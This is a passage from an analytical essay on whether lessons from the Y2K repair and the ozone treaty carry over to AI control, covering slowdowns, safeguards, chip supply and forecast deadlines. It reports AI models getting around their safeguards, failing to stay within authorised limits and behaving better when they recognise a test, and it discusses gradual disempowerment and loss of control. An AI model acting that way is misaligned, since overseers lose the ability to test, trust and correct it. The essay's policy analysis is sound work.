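The probability that the danger was serious was 50 percent before, so this person has learned almost nothing. In a country that did little, the chance of a quiet New Year might be only 20 percent if the danger was serious. A quiet New Year there would lower the probability of serious danger from 50 percent to 17 percent, so Italy and the small firms matter much more to the dispute than New York or London. If suppliers' patches and late repairs raised the chance of a quiet New Year from 20 percent to 60 percent,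 the probability of serious danger would fall only to 38 percent. The replies to Quiggin therefore weaken his evidence but don't cancel it.

### The comparison nobody made

Researchers could have settled much of the dispute by comparing organisations that had spent very different amounts on Y2K preparation but matched in size, industry, the age of their software and how much of it they had written themselves. They would have needed to count failures in each group for a year or more, check records for errors nobody had noticed, and add up the cost of outages and repairs.

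Some similar organizations spent very different amounts on Y2K. Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1 percent of that. He doubted that their systems were different enough to justify the gap. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds, while their Korean and Czech counterparts, with similar equipment, did nothing.

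The study would not have had to be very large. If failures affected 5 percent of firms that had done nothing and 1 percent of firms that had made repairs, researchers would have needed about 280 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The British awareness survey of 1995 was nearly as large.

Matching the organisations would have been the hard part, because those that spent most were often those that depended most on computers. A crude comparison would have made the repair look less useful than it was. Both groups would also have received the suppliers' patches, so the study could have shown what an organisation gained from its own spending, but not what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

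Few people had a reason to pay for a study of whether the repairs had been necessary. Companies that had spent heavily did not want to learn that they had wasted the money, and Anderson complained that many refused to share what they had found. Firms that had done nothing had no reason to say so publicly. The Senate committee and the international center disbanded within about two months of the date change, and their staff and contacts were lost. Quiggin thinks there was also little interest in criticizing the programme because hardly anyone in authority had opposed it.

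Without such a study, it remains uncertain whether most of the money was wasted, even if Quiggin was right about most systems. A small number of critical systems in large organisations could have accounted for much of the cost, and nobody has published a cost breakdown that would settle the question. In a reply to readers of his retrospective, Quiggin agreed that the repair had been a success for programmers in big organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. He objects to the time and money that everyone else spent on faults they could have ignored.

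### The 2038 problem

Computers face another known date in 2038. Older versions of Unix, a family of operating systems that many critical programs run on, record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. They store it in 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether the number is positive or negative, so the largest possible count is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds, or about 68 years

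The count reaches this limit on 19 January 2038. A second later it becomes a large negative number, which the software reads as a date in December 1901. Using 64 digits postpones the limit by about 290 billion years. As with two-digit years, the problem appears earlier in software that handles future dates. A program that stores the end date of a fifteen-year loan made in 2026 already has to handle a date in 2041.

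In 2000 the Senate committee did not expect 2038 to cause widespread trouble, because Y2K had made people more aware of such dates. An article in The Conversation also predicts that engineers will replace most of the affected systems long before then. Like Y2K, the 2038 problem is a single event in an industry used to constant upgrades, two features that Davison and his colleague John Phillimore think made Y2K easy to act on. But neither forecast is based on a count of the systems that still use 32-bit time.

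About eleven years remain. By de Jager's account, nobody was working on Y2K that long before 2000. Some people have started earlier this time. One of the programmers who replied to Quiggin was already converting the embedded systems he works on. During the Y2K repair, laboratory software engineers found a similar fault in a file that had room for only nine digits of Unix time. It would have failed in September 2001, when the count reached a billion.

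A known date does not give every owner a reason to act. Waiting to fix an office computer until it fails will probably be good enough in 2038, as it was in 2000. Waiting is much riskier for a controller that nobody can update and that people depend on, because the owner would have to find and install a replacement while the system was down. Yet an owner who expects to have sold or scrapped that controller by 2038 has as little reason to check it now as de Jager's boss had in 1978.

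## Whether AI control has cheap substitutes and few losers

Some writers on artificial intelligence take the ozone treaty and the Y2K repair as proof that people can cooperate against a technical danger before the worst harm occurs. Others reply that both problems were unusually easy to solve, and that AI lacks the features that made them easy.

*Y2K*, the LessWrong post about Thomas's lecture, presents the repair as a hopeful example for people who worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, draws a similar lesson from ozone. He called the Montreal Protocol "kind of a blueprint" in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention with Susan Solomon. He thinks people who believe the AI race is inevitable will never look for an alternative. Aaron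 Scher, who has helped draft a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), also cites Montreal. But in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he warns against concluding from such precedents that his treaty would be normal or easy.

On the other side, Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, accepts that Montreal shows swift action is possible, but finds no consensus about AI and even less willingness to coordinate. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster, such as Chernobyl or the financial crisis of 2007–08. Ozone fits that view better than Y2K does, because the Antarctic hole appeared before the treaty, while most of the Y2K repairs came before the failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum*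 (2025) takes a middle position. It attributes Montreal's success to clear science, available alternatives and money for poorer countries, and suggests that AI agreements could copy some of this, but adds that AI moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition.

The two sides mostly agree about the history but dispute whether the same conditions hold for AI. Solomon herself raised the main doubt when she told Harris that the chemical companies had no great reason to hold on to CFCs, which weren't a big source of profit, whereas AI companies are thinking about enormous amounts of money. If she is right, AI control would need a very good substitute or a way to deal with very powerful losers.

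### Systems that answer but do not act

Much of the worry about control concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running software. One possible substitute is a system that only answers questions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and his colleagues proposed one called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely each answer is to be true, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. They hope it could speed up research and check what AI agents are about to do.

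Whether an AI system without goals could replace an agent depends on the use, as it did with substitutes for CFCs. Such a system could give a doctor a second opinion on a scan, but a company that wants its software fixed overnight needs an agent. Some uses are in between. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model had designed more efficient quantum circuits. The model proposed a design, got a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with nobody involved between rounds. A question-answering system could propose the designs while a simple program ran the loop.

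Anyone could use that loop to turn a question-answering system into an agent, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers, whereas the owner of a refrigerator could not turn HFC-134a back into CFC-12. A rule against agents would therefore have to cover what people do with models as well as which models companies sell.

Customers would bear most of the cost of replacing agents with systems that only give advice. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. With an agent, the employee spends one hour checking the work, while with an adviser, the employee still has five hours of work to do. At $60 an hour, the adviser adds $240 in labor per task, even if the developer gives it away. By contrast, a refrigerator with a substitute chemical kept food just as cold, and the buyer paid only a few dollars more. A ban on agents would create a market for systems like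 the one Bengio proposes, but in many uses buyers would get a worse product. Its price is also unknown, since Bengio and his colleagues have published only a research plan.

### The same systems with stronger safeguards

A developer can also keep the product and add safeguards, such as tests before release, monitoring during use and better security against theft. This is closest to what happened with refrigerators, because the customer gets nearly the same product.

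The catalytic converter may be a better precedent than any CFC substitute, since it made an existing product cleaner. In Solomon's account, the American Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut smog-forming emissions from new cars by 90 percent without telling them how. Industry leaders complained in Washington that this was impossible, but a General Motors engineer privately told a committee staff member that the company could build a clean car if the government told it to. The industry met the target, somewhat later than the law demanded. This gives some reason to hope that a strict rule would produce better AI safeguards, though regulators could measure exhaust emissions, and the effectiveness of AI safeguards may be harder to measure.

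According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. These are the company's own claims, and they aren't enough to calculate what its safeguards cost, but they suggest that skilled people and time are a large part of that cost.

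Developers will probably have to pay this cost repeatedly. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that companies could deal with ozone depletion by investing once, at some point over several years. Y2K was similar in that, as the post's author notes, a bank did not face a new variant of the bug after sending its consultants home. But a more capable AI model may defeat protections that worked on the previous one, so the developer has to test and strengthen them for each generation.

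Safeguards may also stop being enough. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If they are right, stronger safeguards are a substitute for today's products but not for the ones developers most want to build.

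Companies would invest more in safeguards if a rule made it expensive to go without them. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, says that people do not tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. Customers who feel that way have little reason to pay extra for safety. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes making developers hold tradable permits for large amounts of computing power. Developers could lower their costs by investing in evaluation, security and safeguards, and random audits would catch cheats. Limits on CFCs led companies to invest in the substitute HFC-134a, and permits could do the same for AI safeguards, provided auditors could tell a good safeguard from one that merely looked good.

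*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises a different objection, that safe AI would not end the pressure to compete. That is true, but refrigerator makers kept competing after they gave up CFCs, and their competition did not harm the ozone layer. Competition threatens control only if it leads companies to skip safeguards or to hand over decisions faster than people can supervise them.

### Slower development

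A slowdown would give people the same systems later, with more time to prepare for them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares its main cost to that of environmental rules, which also give up some economic benefits. The discounting used for the ozone treaty gives a rough idea of the size. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, postponing a stream of benefits by *t* years loses this share of its value:

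1 − 1/1.05^*t*

A delay of six weeks loses about 0.6 percent of the benefits, and a delay of a year about 4.8 percent. If moving at full speed carried a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed all the benefits, a six-week delay would have to cut that chance to less than about 9.5 percent to be worthwhile, and a year's delay would have to cut it to less than 5.5 percent. The calculation leaves out any other harm from the disaster, which would favour waiting, and people who might die before a new treatment arrived, which would favour speed.

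The world as a whole could lose fairly little from a short delay, but a single developer that waited could lose a great deal, because its customers can go to a rival that did not. A rule on the pace of AI development mainly has to make the rivals wait too, whereas a CFC rule had to create demand for a new chemical.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked Congress for something like this. Among other measures, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Altman and Brockman prefer to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with society raising the limits as safety methods improve.

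Scher and his colleagues would go much further. Their draft treaty, outlined in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), sets its limits in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a computer performs to train a model. Inspectors would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, and the treaty would ban it above 10²⁴. The treaty would cover any group of computers with at least the computing power of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip.

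A little arithmetic shows why the treaty could leave smaller groups alone. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ such calculations a second, and in practice training might use 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

to reach the banned amount. Most households and small firms would therefore lose little directly. But Finke notes that better data and better methods would keep improving AI under a fixed limit. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years the same 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 32 times as much does now, and the limit would have to fall. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that the political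 will does not exist.

### Why nobody can test AI control as engineers tested for Y2K

In the Y2K repair, engineers knew what the fault was and could look for it by setting a clock forward. No clock setting makes an AI model reveal how it will behave once people rely on it, so developers run many tests and look for bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

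(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95 percent confident that a system's true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure, because a system that failed at rate *p* would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For a rate of one in a million, that means about three million clean tests. The results are good evidence only if the tests resemble real use. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better in it, which a payroll system could not do.

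*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere, attributes much of the ozone treaty's success to its regulating something simple to count. Countries had to limit the production and consumption of specific chemicals, which inspectors could measure directly, and did not have to argue over the thickness of the ozone layer. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) similarly gives some of the credit to the treaty's clearly defined scope.

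Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a kilogram of CFCs because it can be measured. But the danger from a given amount of computing power changes as methods improve, whereas a kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever makes it. Josephine Schwab, in an online discussion of AI and climate policy, suggests measuring capabilities instead and stopping companies from deploying models that pass certain thresholds. Such thresholds track the danger more closely, but they don't establish when a company's safeguards are good enough for it to continue.

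OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards work before moving to the next level of capability. Engineers in other industries call this kind of organised argument and its evidence a safety case. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would first establish whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

For the level of capability itself, UA.News reports, OpenAI suggests a measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives a whole passage the probability *P*, and the passage has *N* pieces, its perplexity is

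*P*^(−1/*N*)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. One reason is that developers divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, 2^(−200). If one developer divides it into 100 pieces, the perplexity is 2² = 4. If the other divides it into 125, the perplexity is 2^1.6, or about 3, although the models predicted the passage equally well. A regulator could require everyone to use the same method, but would still be measuring how capable a model is rather than whether people can control it.

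Finke finds the same difficulty in deciding when to relax an international limit. A condition that captures the real danger is usually hard to verify, while a simple one, such as a fixed date, may have little to do with the danger. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the wording of whatever condition governments chose. He suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out better conditions, and says that how to judge progress on safety is an open problem.

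### Who would lose and who would gain

CFC producers got little of their income from CFCs (2 percent at DuPont), and the losers most dependent on the chemicals were small, but AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives some idea of the amounts. The share sale figure comes from UA.News, the revenue figures from Reuters and Axios, and the total of spending plans, compiled by the *Financial Times*, from Tom's Hardware.

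| What the figure covers | Amount | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Press report |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | More than $65 billion | Unaudited, from one unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |
| Investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | About $725 billion | Companies' plans after the first quarter, not all for AI |

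Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company took in over the past twelve months. Even half the annualised figures would pay for a lot of lobbying.

Through the Multilateral Fund, the ozone treaty's members compensated countries that expected to lose from the treaty. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, after more than thirty years. Anthropic raised about 16 times as much in a single share sale. Governments could still help poorer countries get safe AI, but it is hard to imagine them compensating investors in AI companies.

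Chip makers would lose as well. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down. His company sells the equipment for training and running AI, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Businesses waiting for better agents would wait longer. Nearly everyone would gain from safer development, but few people would notice, because the gain would be a disaster that didn't happen.

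### Whether a developer could profit as DuPont did

DuPont could expect to earn more from the substitutes once governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. An AI developer might instead profit from regulation by selling each model for longer. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slower pace would suit the laboratories because each generation of models costs so much more than the last.

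Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $1.5 billion a month after running costs. If a better model replaces it after six months, the developer loses $1 billion. If rules keep it competitive for nine months, the developer makes $3.5 billion. A developer gets those extra months only if its rivals have to wait as well, so it has a commercial reason to want a law. A developer that is behind might prefer to keep racing.

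David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs. If they came to $100 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.15 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would owe five times its revenue.

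Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies whose models are the most powerful or nearly so. He leaves the threshold to regulators, so a start-up can't yet know whether it would be exempt. An exemption could also cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety advocates.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture. He says real capture develops over years and mostly in private, while this argument is taking place in public, where people already distrust the industry. That is a fair point about the essays, but companies also work on legislation less publicly. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. According to UA.News, one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal law would override state law. In his November essay, Amodei said states should be free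 to set stricter rules. Chesterman describes a wider pattern of technology companies accepting regulation in theory but opposing specific proposals.

The regulatory capture objection is strongest against paperwork that costs every company the same, and weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which would restrict the leading developers first. DuPont also stood to gain from the rules it supported, and the ozone layer still benefited. A company's motive for supporting a rule is a reason to check who writes the thresholds, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

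### Whether acting alone pays

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition suggests Anthropic did not expect to gain by pausing alone.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Huamani and Chan point out that any of these leaders could in theory have slowed down already,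 but that their proposals depend on the others joining in.

Later in September, OpenAI did act alone, pausing the training and evaluation of most of its more capable models after one of them got around its safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI has since said that the pause set it back against competitors, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

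These decisions suggest that a developer will stop by itself when it has a specific reason to fear its own model. An accident could bring lawsuits and lost customers, so the developer gets much of the benefit of preventing one. Anthropic's latest delay goes a little further. On 30 November, Amodei said the company would put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model in research to make later models more capable. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

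Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent that day to $106.45, which added roughly $265 billion to the company's value, judging by its price and valuation when it went public. But a broker recommended the shares on the same day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise may be unrelated to the delay. A six-week delay is also short, and UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a delay beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

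A longer pause by one company would do little about the danger from the others. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent

If one company stops, the risk falls to 7.8 percent. That company would bear the whole cost of stopping, while everyone would share the benefit of the lower risk. Its rivals might also speed up to win its customers. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can even argue that stopping would increase the risk.

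The ozone treaty raised the benefit of acting for the United States without changing the estimated cost. An agreement among AI developers to pause would also reduce the danger, but it would lower what a pause would cost each of them too, because customers would have no faster rival to turn to. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei wants a law requiring one.

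Such a law would protect American companies from one another but not from foreign rivals. Finke assumes the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-week halt to all American progress would use up about a fifth of that lead, and a 90-day halt about two-fifths. Amodei's waiting period would use up less of the lead than a full halt because other research could continue, but it would apply again to each new generation of models.

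Aza Raskin, Harris's podcast co-host, suggested to Solomon that China might move first. If its government became convinced that developers were building something uncontrollable, it could ban such systems at home, and other countries would have less reason to fear falling behind. Raskin wasn't sure how believable this was. A large country has a better reason than a company to act alone, since it can count the harm avoided across its whole population, as the United States did with skin cancer. But experts disagree so widely about how likely an AI disaster is that nobody can give a government a figure like the EPA's return of $65 for each dollar spent.

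## Whether AI control has concentrated responsibility and a visible deadline

A government that wants every AI developer to slow down has to know who the developers are and when they should slow down. CFC manufacturers were easy to find, since a Dutch minister counted only 38 in the world, and everybody knew the Y2K date. AI has a short list of leading developers but no agreed date.

### The case that a few companies are responsible

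On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Nvidia sells chips, and the other five are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The Dutch minister thought you could put all the CFC makers in one room, and the White House did roughly that with the American AI industry. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven large technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. His list of seven is also short, but it includes Apple and Tesla and omits OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a better guide to who has the money than to who trains the models.

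The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on chip-printing machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia among those taking part, with Taiwan and the European Union as guests. If these governments agreed, they could largely decide who gets advanced chips.

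Training a leading model also takes a building that is hard to hide. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the H100's practical speed in training, about 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer that wanted to reach the threshold in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need

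10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling, that many chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, so an inspector could start by asking the electricity company. By comparison, scientists needed years and a network of air-monitoring stations to trace illegal CFC-11 to two Chinese provinces.

### Models that anyone can download

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the developer controls its use only while it keeps the model to itself. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall or monitor the copies, and users can train away the safeguards.

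The best open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index with 58. That gap doesn't convert directly into months, but several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Finke's assumption that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months is a reasonable guide.

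If a closed model can find flaws in the software that banks use, the banks have a useful head start of seven months to repair them before a similar model is available to everyone. After that, responsibility is spread among the developer, whoever altered the model and whoever ran it, possibly in three different countries. Openly available models somewhat resemble the CFCs in old refrigerators, which kept leaking after the factories had closed. Unlike CFCs, which decay, a copy of a model lasts as long as somebody keeps it, though newer models will make it less impressive.

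The number of developers will also grow as a given capability takes fewer chips to develop. If better chips and training methods halved the 29,000 chips needed for a given capability every year, the number would fall to 16 in about eleven years, or in about five and a half if it halved every six months. Sixteen chips is the smallest group that Scher and his colleagues want their treaty to cover. The leading developers would benefit from the same improvements and would probably stay ahead, so a short list of companies could still be responsible for the newest capabilities. But that list would not include everyone who could develop capabilities that were new five years earlier.

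### Rivalry over chips

Members of the ozone treaty gave other countries a reason to join by refusing to trade CFCs with non-members. Chips could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement, because a country that wanted the best ones would have to accept the rules.

The United States already restricts chip sales, but it does so to stay ahead of China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent thinks American laboratories need their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

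This policy weakens the threat before there is a treaty to enforce with it. If China can't get the best chips even by signing, the prospect of getting them gives it no reason to sign, and it has a strong reason to make its own. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while the country builds up its own chip industry. He believes that industry is many years behind, but he has an obvious reason to say so. The restrictions may also be evaded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

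The other countries in the supply chain have shown little interest in using it to enforce safety rules. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The governments best placed to limit AI through chips have therefore told their companies to expect light regulation.

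### Systems that break their instructions and systems that follow them

A developer can be held responsible when its AI system acts outside its instructions, for example by entering a computer network without permission. The developer knows which model was involved and can usually switch the system off, and a court can order the developer to pay for the damage. Payment matters because the harm falls mostly on others. A company that neglected its Y2K repairs lost its own payroll system, but a company whose AI agent breaks into a competitor's computers loses little unless the law makes it pay. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering whether and how existing liability laws could make companies pay for such harm.

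People could also lose control to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Companies have to please customers, and customers have money mainly because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, people lose this influence even if they can still vote. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

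Control can pass to AI without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval for each decision is slower than a rival that does not, so it hands more decisions to AI or loses business. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on the state for it.

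Small steps can add up to a large transfer. If organisations each year gave AI one-tenth of the decisions that people still made, the share left to people after *t* years would be

0.9^*t*

If people handed AI a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they would make fewer than half of all decisions after seven years and about 12 percent after twenty. Each year's transfer would be smaller than the last, and nobody could name the year in which people lost control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. Much of the work of preventing it would have to happen where people use AI, outside the organizations that develop it.

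Responsibility for Y2K was just as scattered, but the repair still got done. Each owner who ignored the bug risked its own business, so thousands of separate decisions produced roughly the right result. Gradual disempowerment creates the opposite incentive, because each organisation that hands decisions to AI usually gains by it. Scattered responsibility is therefore a much greater obstacle for AI than it was for Y2K.

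Jedlička thinks such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. The American elections of November 2026 partly support him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

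But people can see a data centre and worry about what it does to their electricity bill. They are less likely to notice how many loan applications a bank decides by machine, and limiting where data centres are built does not limit that. Voters' ability to push back in 2026 is also compatible with the argument of Kulveit and his colleagues, who expect resistance to get harder once governments and companies depend less on people's work. If they are right, that is a reason to set limits early. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Regular figures like these might reveal gradual disempowerment as readings in Antarctica revealed ozone loss.

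Governments have reserved at least one kind of decision for people. Bessent said in a television interview that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency, which quoted Xi as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent did not say what counts as major or how either country could check the other's compliance.

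### Why a disputed date works differently

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's target for its own automated researcher. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated when an AI system will build its successor without people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of well over a thousand people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts and people with good forecasting records for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

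| Who | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor without people | About 60 percent likely by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI's superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
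| FRI's experts | The same | 2050 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. FRI's definition is very demanding, and its dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. OpenAI and Clark also work in a business that attracts investors by promising rapid progress. But FRI has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of these dates is a forecast of when people will lose control. Control might fail well before an AI system could do every office job, or it might hold long afterwards.

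A manager in the 1990s who had four years of Y2K work to do could calculate the last safe day to start, which was 1 January 1996. One who started a year later would certainly finish late. Now take someone who thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2050, and that preparations would take four years. If they begin in January 2027 they finish in January 2031, and the chance that AI arrives first is

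3 ÷ 22 = 14 percent

If they begin a year later, the chance is 18 percent, and every further year of delay adds 4 to 5 percentage points. That is a serious risk, but no single year's delay turns success into failure, so each year people can make a respectable case for waiting one more.

People can also choose the AI forecast that suits them, just as delegations at the ozone talks could choose among models until UNEP compared them side by side. A company that wants to keep building AI can cite a 2050 forecast to regulators and a 2028 forecast to investors. Nobody could choose the Y2K deadline, and everyone found out on 1 January 2000 how well they had prepared.

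### Capability thresholds as deadlines

Ozone depletion had no natural deadline, so governments wrote dates into the Montreal Protocol, and factories had to plan for them whatever their owners thought of the atmospheric science. AI developers have tried tying their duties to capabilities rather than to dates. A developer defines a dangerous level of ability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The advantage is that nobody has to agree on a forecast beforehand.

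OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how little notice this can give. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical", according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Sponsors introduced the House bill in July, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

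Reaching the threshold also did not stop the release. Two days later OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The limit may have been a sensible precaution, but OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and decided what should follow. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries could not decide for themselves when the 1998 deadline had arrived. A capability threshold would work more like that deadline if an outside body did the testing and the consequences were fixed in advance.

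### Legal dates

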